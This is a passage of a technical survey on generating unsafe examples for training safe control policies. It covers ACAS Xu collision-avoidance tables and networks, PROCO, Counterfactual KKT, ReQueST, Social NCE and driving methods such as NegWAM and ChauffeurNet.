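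In the six-variable aircraft problem, DeepReach mislabelled 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, while the new method mislabelled 0.06%. The new method raised more false alarms, in 0.65% of the safe states compared with 0.32% for DeepReach, but that seems a good trade. Givens and colleagues also tested each network in a safety filter, starting every run in a state that the exact solution had shown to be safe. A separate DeepReach network steered an adversary. The aircraft collided in 16% of runs with no filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with the new method. The best possible turns should have avoided a collision from these starting states, so most of the remaining collisions presumably came from mistimed or badly chosen turns.

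Without the term that discourages labelling everything unsafe, the network labelled everything unsafe. In the three-variable problem, 35% of runs with the resulting filter ended in a collision, about twice the rate with no filter. The filter uses the slope of the network's output to choose evasive turns, and that slope had probably become meaningless.

### Where to look for unsafe states

Training a network on computed labels requires choosing which states to label. If 1% of states are unsafe and states are sampled uniformly, 99 out of every 100 samples will be safe on average, and most of those will be far from any unsafe state. The problem gets worse with more variables. A ball that just fits inside a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and about 0.01% in thirteen, so an unsafe region that is wide along every axis can still occupy very little of the space.

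In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to train networks to predict whether a system will reach an unsafe state within a time limit. They labelled each state by simulating a known model from it. Uniform sampling produced too few unsafe examples, and the networks were relatively inaccurate. So whenever uniform sampling found an unsafe state, they drew extra samples from a small region around it, enough to make the safe and unsafe totals comparable. With 5,000 to 20,000 samples, their best networks reached accuracies between 99.82% and 100% on models of a neuron, an inverted pendulum and a quadcopter.

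At worst, these networks wrongly classified 0.07% of all test states, safe and unsafe, as safe. If only 1% of the states were unsafe, that would mean missing 7% of the unsafe ones. Phan and colleagues kept their test samples uniform so that the extra unsafe examples in training wouldn't distort the measured accuracy.

Sampling around an unsafe state helps most when that state is close to the boundary of the unsafe region. Deep inside the region, neighbouring states are also unsafe and add little information about where it ends. Yang and colleagues search along the boundary for errors in a safety network. An ordinary search for these errors follows the steepest direction and must take tiny steps near the boundary to avoid crossing it. Their search runs parallel to the boundary, so it can take longer steps. The samples depend on the safety network's mistakes but not on which states a control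 policy visits.

Another way to concentrate the samples is to divide the state space into boxes. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) compute bounds on a safety network's output across each box. They split any box whose bounds are too loose to prove it correct, try again, and add training samples from the boxes that remain unproven. Large, easy regions need only a few boxes, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

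Local searches can also miss whole regions. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), an adversarial search in a high-dimensional system may cover only a small part of the states where a safety network fails. Combining boundary samples with samples from the rest of the state space therefore makes sense.

### A table for avoiding aircraft

Aircraft collision avoidance is the most developed example of computing a policy from a model. After an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration developed TCAS, a system of fixed rules that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) prepared a report for the agency on computing the logic from a model instead, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*.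 Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argued that making TCAS's logic more robust required a fundamental redesign. The resulting family of systems is called ACAS X.

Engineers compute the ACAS X logic by dynamic programming, which works backwards like the boat calculation but with expected costs in place of marks. The score of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

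where r is the immediate reward, negative for something undesirable, and P is the probability of each next state. The system takes the action with the highest score. The scores reflect unnecessary alerts as well as collisions, so a low score does not always mean that an action is dangerous.

The probabilities come from a statistical model of how aircraft move. Engineers also need realistic encounters to test the logic, and Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe an encounter model based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. Even here, engineers needed observations of how pilots behave in addition to the equations of flight.

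ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has seven state variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose safe vertical separation, and the previous advice. Its horizontal logic advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn left or right. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked from a table with 120 million states and 600 million scores. Even after engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180, it took up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. A version under 120 megabytes would have fit on older hardware.

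Julian and colleagues reduced the table to 2.4 megabytes by training a network of about 600,000 parameters on it. A network trained to minimise the average error in the scores gave the table's advice in only 72 to 74% of the states that called for a turn, because the best two actions often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. Penalising errors more heavily when they might change the chosen action raised this to between 90 and 94%.

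That network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so 45 small networks replaced it, each covering one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. The difference is too small to matter, but the result shows that a policy trained entirely on computed scores can perform as well on average as the table that supplied them.

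### Errors in the networks and the table

Some failures did not show up in the average. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a solver that can prove whether a network's output obeys a stated property for every input in a range. Most of the properties they checked held, but one network could recommend a different turn from the table's when the aircraft were far apart in altitude. They planned to fix this by retraining.

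Checks like these cover a single decision, but a collision results from many. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the ways for two aircraft to be within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 sets of states. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether these would have given the advice that led from there into the set. They repeated this until they reached a starting position outside the system's range or ran out of possible earlier states.

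The search usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute, even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant response to the network's commands and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast intruder came within range, about 60,000 feet away, but still could not get clear. A longer range might have prevented this collision, so the network's approximation of the table may not be at fault. Bak and Tran did not test the table itself, so it is unknown how many of these collisions it would also have caused.

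This search tests the networks by computing backward from collisions. The collisions and the equations of motion are known in advance, but the networks' decisions determine which earlier states lead to a collision. The search could therefore find mistakes specific to these networks.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the certified ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states but only 57 to 70% of the states that required a turn. The "clear of conflict" states form a large, uniform group, while the turn states lie in narrow regions where the right advice changes quickly, so this looks like the sampling problem again. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the networks were probably trained on an earlier version of the logic.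 The certified tables contain about 450 million states, against 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues used.

The certified tables have faults too. Boniol and colleagues tested them against the ten properties from *Reluplex*, and four of the properties failed for at least one of the five tables. One of the four requires that the system never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height. Dynamic programming finds the best actions for the costs and probabilities that engineers give it, but those actions may not be the ones the engineers expect.

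Boniol and colleagues also shrank the tables without using a network. They stored only the chosen advice and merged repeated patterns, which cut each table from 944 megabytes to less than three. The compressed tables give exactly the same advice as the originals, and on a desktop computer they ran faster on average than the networks. However, they omit the scores, which the system needs when several aircraft are nearby. Still, when a problem is small enough to compute in full, engineers may do better to use the answer directly than to train a policy on it. Training on computed pairs is more useful when there are too many variables for a table, but then the labels are approximate too.

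## Generating unsafe pairs when the equations or the rules are only partly known

Many robots lack reliable equations of motion, and some lack a precise statement of what they must avoid. Engineers can still generate unsafe pairs by training a network on recordings to predict the next state without the equations. If they have no exact constraint, they can use a sentence in plain English, an expert's choices, or a person's judgement of whether a situation is dangerous.

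Xue and colleagues start from a written constraint in their method, PROCO. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead infer the constraint from an expert's behaviour, using the Counterfactual KKT method from their paper *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an older method, ReQueST, which shows a person imagined situations.

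| Method | What engineers need | What decides that a pair is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| PROCO | Recordings of safe behaviour and a constraint in words | A program that applies a strict version of the constraint to predicted states |
| Counterfactual KKT | Recordings of an expert and the reward the expert was pursuing | A higher predicted reward than the expert's |
| ReQueST | Recordings that cover the surroundings, and a person's time | The person's judgement |

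### From a written rule to unsafe pairs

PROCO is meant for datasets that contain few or no unsafe moments. Besides the recordings, engineers supply a description of the constraint and an explanation of what each number in the state means. They can also supply up to 100 recorded unsafe transitions for checking, if they have them.

A large language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments) turns the description into a cost function, a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. Xue and colleagues prompt the model to make the program stricter than the constraint, so that it also flags states close to a violation. They then run the program on the data. It has to flag all 100 unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it misses either target, they send the percentages back to the model and request a revision, up to ten times.

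In one task, a robot pushing a box had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. Despite the prompt, the first program set the limit at exactly 0.3 metres, and together with its rule for pillars it flagged only 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.6 metres for hazards and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres and became the final version. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first program allowed a 5% margin but still missed two of the 100 unsafe examples, because the state records the speed only at the end of each step and the robot may have gone faster in between. The language model's final program used a 15% margin.

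Next, Xue and colleagues train seven networks to predict the next state from a state and an action, and keep the five that do best on recordings held back from training. They take a recorded state, add random noise to the action the current policy would choose, and have the networks predict what follows. If any of the five predicts a state that the cost function forbids, the pair counts as unsafe. Suppose the networks predict the robot will end up 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.44 metres from a hazard. The average is outside the 0.45-metre limit, but the last prediction is inside it, so the pair gets an unsafe label. The researchers discard simulated runs that contain no violation. PROCO is partly a form of testing, because the policy in training chooses the actions, but the tests run inside a learned model and a rule supplies the labels.

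The last step passes the danger back to earlier states. It estimates Q_h, the worst constraint value that the best possible policy would still run into, with the update

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max( h(s), max over s′ of min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) ).

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and s′ ranges over the networks' predictions. Taking the minimum over a′ assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible from then on, and taking the maximum over s′ assumes that the worst prediction is correct. For recorded transitions, the update uses the actual next state. Xue and colleagues prove that the pessimistic score is never lower than the score any single network would give. So if the networks' predictions always included the true next state and γ were close enough to 1, every infeasible state would get an unsafe score.

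### Why a distant violation is harder to detect

Learned models are never that accurate, and a small error in each predicted step adds up over a long prediction. Xue and colleagues derive a bound that includes this error. If *s* is infeasible and the violation comes *t* steps later, then

Q_h(s, a) ≥ (1 − γᵗ)·h_min + γᵗ·E[h(s_t)] − γᵗ·t·K·δ.

The number δ limits how wrong the model can be in a single step, K limits how much a wrong prediction can change the expected value of h, and h_min is the value of h in a safe state. The bound guarantees that the state looks unsafe only if the right-hand side is above zero. The last term grows with t because each step adds another Kδ of possible error.

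If h is 1 for unsafe states and −1 for safe ones, γ = 0.99, Kδ = 0.05, and a violation is certain, the right-hand side is 0.93 one step before the violation and 0.36 ten steps before it. It is negative at 17 or more steps, so the state might look safe. Even with a perfect model, discounting would make the right-hand side negative at 69 steps.

The strict cost function moves the limit from 0.3 to 0.45 metres so that the prediction can be shorter. A robot drifting towards a hazard at 5 centimetres per step then reaches the forbidden zone three steps sooner, so the prediction can be three steps shorter. But the robot also loses some ground it could have used safely.

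In practice, Xue and colleagues predict only one step ahead. When they predicted two steps, the average cost (their measure of violations) rose from 0.60 to 0.87, and with five steps it rose to 4.41. Nearly all of the increase came from navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, and longer predictions did little harm in tasks with simulated running and swimming robots. With one-step predictions, warnings about more distant violations have to come from the update, which carries estimates of danger back along the recorded trajectories.

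### What PROCO gains and what it gives up

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems. They removed all unsafe data from the training recordings.

| Algorithm | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
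|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

The standard for "safe" here is lenient. The costs are divided by ten, and a task counts as safe if the result is 1 or below, so a run can violate the constraint at about ten steps and still count as safe, although the constraint is supposed to hold at every step.

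The reward also fell. On a scale where 0 is the lowest total reward in the recordings and 1 is the highest, FISOR and PROCO together scored below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, and 0.01 or less on three of the four button-pressing tasks. A robot that hardly moves breaks few constraints, so some of the improvement in safety probably comes from inactivity. The results for two running robots are more impressive because they had no violations and still earned about half of the maximum reward.

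The strict cost function produces much of the improvement even without the generated pairs. When Xue and colleagues used it only to relabel the recordings, with no predicted violations, FISOR's cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27. Using only the predicted violations reduced it to 1.01, and combining the two reduced it to 0.60. Asking the language model for a program that was no stricter than the constraint raised the cost to 1.51, and skipping the feedback raised it to 1.45. An engineer with a good written rule and no dynamics model could therefore get most of the benefit on these tasks.

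Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO to another algorithm will not make that algorithm underestimate danger more than before, however inaccurate the model is. The theorem concerns the danger scores of recorded states, and the trained policies still committed more violations in three of the 51 comparisons. In two of these, a walking robot went from within the safety limit to well outside it.

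They put some of the unsafe recordings back to test whether generated violations can replace real ones. With 10% restored, FISOR still had a cost of about 7 alone, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO, and it made little difference which 10% they chose. As they restored more, PROCO's reward stayed roughly the same and its cost rose moderately. They suspect the cost rose because the policy partly imitates its data, which now included unsafe actions. FISOR alone became a reasonable choice only when all of the unsafe recordings were restored, and it then earned more reward than PROCO but was less safe. This supports using generated pairs when real violations are scarce, which is their intended use.

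PROCO needs a constraint that a program can check from the numbers in the state. It doesn't yet work from camera images, because vision-language models can't write an accurate enough cost function for pixels, and using one to judge every image would take too much computation.

### Working out the rule from what an expert avoids

Sometimes an expert obeys a constraint that nobody has written down. For example, a warehouse robot might lose one point for every second a delivery takes. An expert operator takes 14 seconds to drive it to the loading bay, going around an empty patch of floor. A learned model predicts that driving straight across would take 10. The operator wanted to save time but passed up four points, so presumably something ruled out the shortcut, such as a wet floor. Counterfactual KKT would label the shortcut unsafe. Another detour, taking 16 seconds, scores worse than the operator's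 route, so it gets no label, whether or not it is safe.

Zhang and colleagues automate this reasoning as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a recording and make 64 variants by adding random noise to the expert's actions.
3. Use the network to predict where each variant leads, and where the expert's own actions lead from the same start.
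4. Add up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. Without this estimate, a variant in which the robot sprints and then falls over could look like an improvement.
5. Keep the variants that score higher than the expert, and train a second network, the constraint network, to mark them as unsafe.

These variants supply examples of forbidden behaviour but don't show where the forbidden region ends. To locate this boundary, Zhang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. If moving slightly in some direction would increase the reward and the expert didn't do it, a constraint must have prevented it. Training therefore encourages the constraint network's output to rise in directions that increase the reward, and penalises the network for marking the expert's behaviour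 unsafe.

Training on either the variants or the KKT conditions alone works badly. For a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, the true constraint permitted 77% of a set of test transitions. A network trained only on the variants permitted none of them, one trained only on the KKT conditions permitted 99%, and one trained on both permitted 68%.

A lemma justifies step 5. If the expert's trajectory is the best one the constraint allows, and the model and the estimate of future reward are exact, then any variant that scores higher than the expert must break the constraint at some point. Otherwise, the robot could follow the variant and then continue in the best permitted way, which would give a permitted trajectory better than the expert's and contradict the first assumption.

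The lemma doesn't identify the step at which the variant breaks the constraint. In the warehouse, only the wet patch is dangerous, but the shortcut also includes the dry floor on either side. Zhang and colleagues train the network to raise its average output over the whole variant, so some harmless states are treated as unsafe too. In their tests on five simulated robots, between 75% and 100% of the states in the selected variants violated the constraint.

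This method cannot find dangers that offer no reward. The robot gains nothing by crawling into a wall, so no variant that does so will earn more reward than the expert. A policy trained on the same reward is unlikely to learn to drive into the wall, but it could still do so by mistake.

### What if the expert was careless?

Suppose the warehouse floor was dry and the operator took the long way round out of habit. The recording would be the same as if the floor had been wet, so the method would still label the shorter route unsafe, and the robot would learn to avoid safe floor.

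If the model and the estimate of future reward are exact, a careless expert causes false alarms but no extra missed dangers. Carelessness lowers the score that a variant has to beat, so every forbidden shortcut that beats a careful expert also beats a careless one. Some permitted shortcuts that wouldn't beat a careful expert also beat the careless one, and the method wrongly forbids them.

In one result that fits this pattern, Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler version of the method, without the variants, a single demonstration of a four-legged robot that had to stay above position −3. The method put the limit at −2.05, wrongly ruling out nearly a third of the distance from the origin to the true limit. They link the error to the demonstration, which was further from satisfying the optimality conditions than the other robots' demonstrations were. For a different robot with the same limit,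 the method estimated −2.98.

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments were also imperfect. A program found the shortest route on a coarse grid, and a simple controller steered along it. Even so, the regions that Counterfactual KKT marked as unsafe overlapped well with the true ones. The shared area was 71% of the combined area on average, compared with 43% for ICSDICE, a rival method that also received data from policies that might have broken the constraint. Counterfactual KKT can therefore work with mildly imperfect experts, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the degree of imperfection, so it is unclear how quickly the method gets worse as the expert does.

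Misunderstanding what the expert wanted causes the same kind of error. If the operator drove slowly to protect fragile goods and the reward counts only time, the method will infer a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a related problem by replacing the true reward with a network's approximation. On the four-legged robot with limits on its joint speeds, violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. They reduced the rate to 67 by also training the network to match the slopes of the true reward, but engineers who don't know the reward won't have its slopes.

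With the true reward, policies trained using the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE. They still broke the constraint on 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the robot. The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the policies, Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 additional transitions from imperfect policies, after removing those the constraint network marked unsafe.

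### Showing a person things that never happened

ReQueST assumes even less. Engineers don't know the dynamics, the reward or the unsafe states, but a user can recognise good and dangerous behaviour on sight. Earlier methods also learned from such users, but by showing them recordings of the agent's past behaviour. As Leike and Reddy (2019) explain in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, an agent trained with those methods has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it.

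Reddy and colleagues instead train a model on recordings and search it for imaginary trajectories to show the user. They look for four kinds:

- trajectories on which several reward networks disagree, because a label would settle the disagreement;
- trajectories with a high predicted reward, to catch cases where the networks mistake bad behaviour for good;
- trajectories with a low predicted reward, which are likely to be unsafe;
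- trajectories unlike any that the user has labelled.

The search maximises J(τ) + λ·log p(τ), where J measures how well the trajectory τ fits one of these purposes and p is its probability under the model. A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a small λ allows stranger and possibly more informative ones. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward networks train on the labels, and the cycle repeats. The agent starts acting only when the user is satisfied, and plans with the learned reward.

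In the main safety experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained from the lower left corner, close to the goal, but started the test in the upper right, close to the trap. Two baselines learned only from real trajectories in the training setting, which rarely went near the trap. They did not learn to recognise any of the unsafe states and failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states, and its agent never crashed.

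Reddy and colleagues designed this task to expose the baselines' weakness, and they made it easy for ReQueST. They programmed the dynamics by hand, let the search place the agent anywhere on the map, and simulated the user with a program. When the agent started the test in the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. A car-racing game was a fairer test, because the model had to learn from images and the starting conditions stayed the same. ReQueST also beat the baselines there. Its reward peaked near 1,700, while theirs stayed below 1,000. Leaving out the trajectories with low predicted reward hurt most in this game, since the car seldom left the road unless the search made it.

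Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had a first-person view of a simulated arena with three apples to collect and an edge it could fall off. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and a network learned from their recordings to predict video. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching short predicted clips and drawing a curve for each that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

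A standard reinforcement learner eventually collected all three apples, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST's agent collected two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. All of those falls came from mistakes the contractors made while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

Trial and error did even worse in a second version of the arena. The distance between two blocks on the floor determined the reward that a standard learner received, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and barely did the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of imagined scenes rather than from the blocks.

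### Predicting what nobody has recorded

A common objection to all three methods is that safe recordings contain no collisions or skids, so a network trained on them makes its least reliable predictions in the situations where engineers need them most.

PROCO stays close to the data. It predicts only one step from a recorded state, counts near misses as violations and uses the most pessimistic prediction from five networks. The results for longer predictions suggest that this caution is necessary. However, using the most pessimistic prediction helps only if at least one network predicts the danger, and all five learn from the same recordings. If a car has only ever driven on dry roads, all five may predict that it will brake normally on ice.

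Counterfactual KKT can't stay as close. For a simulated robot with a limit on its position, none of the selected variants had broken the constraint after one step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step, because the robot takes time to move. The variants are also far from the expert's behaviour. On the simulated robots, commands range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the altered commands end up at the minimum or maximum. But when Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variants, they found that 92% to 100% contained a real violation of the constraint.

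That check is weaker than it sounds because it applied the true constraint to the states the network predicted, without testing whether the robot would have reached them. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the rejected variants broke the constraint. With such violent commands, most of them may have broken it too. If so, the comparison with the expert adds less than the high percentages suggest.

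The most direct evidence against the objection comes from Rahtz and colleagues. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, retrained the video model, collected new labels and trained the agent again. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The video model's new training data contained no falls, but its clips didn't have to show one, because a person could mark a clip as dangerous from seeing the edge come closer.

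This works when danger approaches gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no intermediate states between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest training the model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. PROCO has a similar difficulty, because a stricter limit is easy to write for distance from a wall but less obvious for a grip.

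Engineers can also avoid such predictions by keeping the policy close to recorded safe behaviour, as in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), or by adding a filter that steers the machine away from states where the model is uncertain.

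## Training a policy on unsafe pairs and on recoveries from them

An unsafe pair specifies an action to avoid in a given state, but not what the policy should do instead. A recovery example adds this by labelling a dangerous state with an action that leads back to safety.

### Why an unsafe pair isn't enough

Suppose the car is 30 metres from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, and its policy accelerates 10% of the time, coasts 85% of the time and brakes hard 5% of the time. An engineer labels coasting unsafe and trains the policy until it never coasts. If the other two actions keep their relative odds, the policy now accelerates two times out of three, which is worse than coasting. The engineer could also label accelerating unsafe, leaving only braking, but that works because this car has just three actions. An arm with twelve joints has endless possible commands, and after training has ruled out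 thousands of them, most of the rest may still be bad. For the car, one recovery example of braking at 8 m/s² would have been enough.

Recovery examples also don't show which errors are dangerous. Suppose a demonstrator brakes at 5 m/s² here for the first half second and fully after that. The car needs at least 3.8 m/s² in that half second, so a policy that brakes at 6.5 m/s² is safe and one that brakes at 3.5 m/s² hits the wall. Both differ from the demonstrator's action by 1.5 m/s², so ordinary cloning penalises them equally. An unsafe pair at 3.5 m/s² would show the policy that braking too weakly is the dangerous error.

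Unsafe actions are usually easier to find than recoveries. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* that far more actions ruin a task than rescue it. They started with a version of π0.5 that hung a roll of tape on a hook in 56% of attempts. After a reinforcement learner used 150 attempts on the real robot to learn corrections for this policy, success fell to 4%. A second learner used the same number of attempts to search for small errors that would make the policy fail, which identified the moments when precision mattered most. Retraining the policy on its original demonstrations, with extra weight on those moments, raised success to 88%. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, but the gap is large. The method makes a policy copy its demonstrator more accurately at critical moments, but it can't add a recovery that the demonstrations lack.

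### Placing negative examples where other people will be

In *Social NCE*, Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020) found an easy way to get negative examples, which are samples of what a network should avoid. They wanted robots to cross crowds without bumping into anyone, and networks to predict pedestrians' paths without predicting collisions. Their recordings showed people and robots avoiding one another, but also gave everyone's position at every moment. Two bodies can't occupy the same place, so the robot must avoid wherever another pedestrian will be in two steps' time.

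Liu and colleagues place eight points in a circle around the recorded future position of every other person in the scene. The circle's radius is 0.6 metres for the robot, and each point gets a little random noise. These points are the negatives, and the one positive is the place where the robot went. A crowd of five pedestrians gives 40 negatives for each moment ahead, without anyone running a policy.

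A *contrastive loss* then trains the network to tell the positive from the negatives. The policy's network first condenses what the robot has observed into an internal representation, from which it computes an action. One small extra network turns this representation into a vector *q*, and another turns each candidate position into a vector *k*. For a single moment ahead, the loss is

L = −log( exp(q·k₀/τ) / Σ exp(q·kₙ/τ) ),

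where k₀ belongs to the positive, the sum covers the positive and all the negatives, and τ is a constant, usually 0.1. All the vectors have length one, so q·k is close to 1 when two of them point the same way. If the network can't tell the 41 positions apart, the fraction is 1/41 and the loss is 3.7. If q·k is 0.9 for the true position and 0.3 for each negative, the fraction is 91% and the loss is 0.09.

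Liu and colleagues add this loss, multiplied by a small weight, to the usual cloning loss. The robot still learns where to go from the cloning loss. The contrastive loss forces the robot's internal representation to keep the information needed to recognise a collision, and affects the robot's output only indirectly.

The method was tested in a simulator where a robot had to get past five pedestrians. The training data consisted of 5,000 runs by an existing policy.

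| Training | Collisions | Time to goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 11.1% | 10.3 s | 0.28 |
| Cloning with randomly placed negatives | 18.6% | 10.3 s | 0.24 |
| Cloning with negatives around other people | 3.4% | 10.3 s | 0.32 |

The robot became safer without becoming slower, so it didn't achieve the lower collision rate by hanging back.

The robot was more dangerous when trained with randomly placed negatives than with none. Liu and colleagues explain that there is often more than one good way through a crowd. If the demonstrator passed on the left, a random negative may fall on an equally good path to the right, and training teaches the network that this path is wrong. Random points also add little information about danger, since the cloning loss already favours the demonstrator's path over other places.

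The collision rate also depended on how far ahead the negatives were. With negatives only one step ahead, the robot collided in 11.2% of runs, no better than with cloning alone. Negatives three steps ahead reduced this to 5.8%, and the 3.4% result came from using all of the first four steps. This is consistent with the argument for labels that cover more than the next step.

Negatives helped most when data was scarce. With 2,000 demonstrations instead of 5,000, the cloned robot collided in 29% of tests, while the robot trained with negatives did about as well as cloning had with 5,000. Liu and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning on 30,000 runs recorded during and after another learner's training, scoring the results from 0 for random play to 100 for the best agent. With all the recordings, negatives raised the score from 80 to 92. With a tenth of the recordings, they raised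 it from 14 to 69, whereas random negatives lowered it to 7. The recordings presumably contained many collisions from the other learner's early attempts, so generated negatives can help even when the data includes real collisions.

Finally, they added the loss to networks that predict the paths of real pedestrians. The share of predictions containing a collision fell from 4.70% to 2.96% for one network and from 1.37% to 0.93% for another. The predictions stayed about as accurate.

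### What an independent team could reproduce

Sen, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility Report*, retrained the main models with the original code and rewrote the code for a different software library. The crowd robot collided in 3.36% of runs with the original code and 3.45% with the new version, compared with the published 3.40%. The two prediction networks had average collision rates of 3.02% and 0.95%, close to the published rates. The largest discrepancy was on one of the five pedestrian datasets, where the first network's collision rate was 1.11% instead of the published 0.61%.

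The low collision rate is therefore well confirmed, but the size of the improvement is less so. Sen and colleagues report no new figures for cloning alone. Their reported 68.9% reduction for the crowd robot matches the drop from the original paper's 11.11% to their 3.45%, so they apparently reused the published baseline. They also report no results for random negatives or offline reinforcement learning, and they ran out of time to retrain two other prediction networks. The evidence that random negatives do harm comes from the original experiments.

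### Near misses for driverless cars

Later methods apply the same idea to other dangers. *ECAM* (2025) uses a contrastive loss to teach a pedestrian-prediction network which parts of a map to avoid, and adds a penalty for every predicted path that hits an obstacle.

*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NegWAM, a recent version for cars that trains a network to predict both future camera images and the car's own path. The researchers first considered drawing failures from the network itself, but when they sampled eight paths for the same scene, the paths differed by only two centimetres on average. They instead used a library of 16,000 stock paths. For each training scene, they keep the paths that average 0.3 to 1 metre from the human driver's path and that a scoring program rates as failures when it replays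 the recorded traffic. About 86% of the training samples have at least one such path.

One of NegWAM's two added losses pushes the network's path away from these negatives. For each negative, the loss is

max(0, 0.9·a − d),

where *a* is the distance from the negative to the human's path and *d* is the distance from the negative to the network's path. If a dangerous path runs 0.8 metres from the human's, the loss pushes the network's path away until they are 0.72 metres apart and then stops. A fixed margin of one metre would have penalised the network for driving exactly as the human did. The other loss trains the network to recognise which paths suit the scene.

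NegWAM scored 40.4 on a combined measure of driving quality in difficult scenes, about 4% better than the best comparable model. On routine scenes it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9. These gains are much smaller than the crowd robot's, although a combined score doesn't show how much the number of collisions changed. The recorded traffic can't react to the car, so the scoring program sometimes labels a path as a failure when another driver would have made room.

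### A mistake and the way back

These methods rely on the demonstrations to supply the right action. Bansal and colleagues generated training examples for ChauffeurNet in which the car deviates and then recovers. The network receives an overhead view of the road, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, and predicts the car's path over the next two seconds.

To generate an example, Bansal and colleagues take a stretch of recorded driving and keep its start and end. They move the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turn it by up to 60 degrees, and fit a smooth curve through the three points. They train the network with the shifted position as the car's current position, so it learns from the rest of the curve how to get back to the lane. They discard curves that are too sharp to drive, but keep those on which the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

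They also add a collision loss, which measures how much the network's predicted position overlaps with other objects:

L_collision = (1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y).

The sum covers every pixel of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. B is the predicted probability that the car will cover that pixel, and Obj is 1 if another object covers it and 0 otherwise. With ordinary recordings, the collision loss soon stops having any effect, because the human driver never hit anything and a network that copies the driver well has zero overlap. Some of the generated curves run into other vehicles. A network that copies one of these curves overlaps with the vehicle, so the loss keeps correcting it throughout training.

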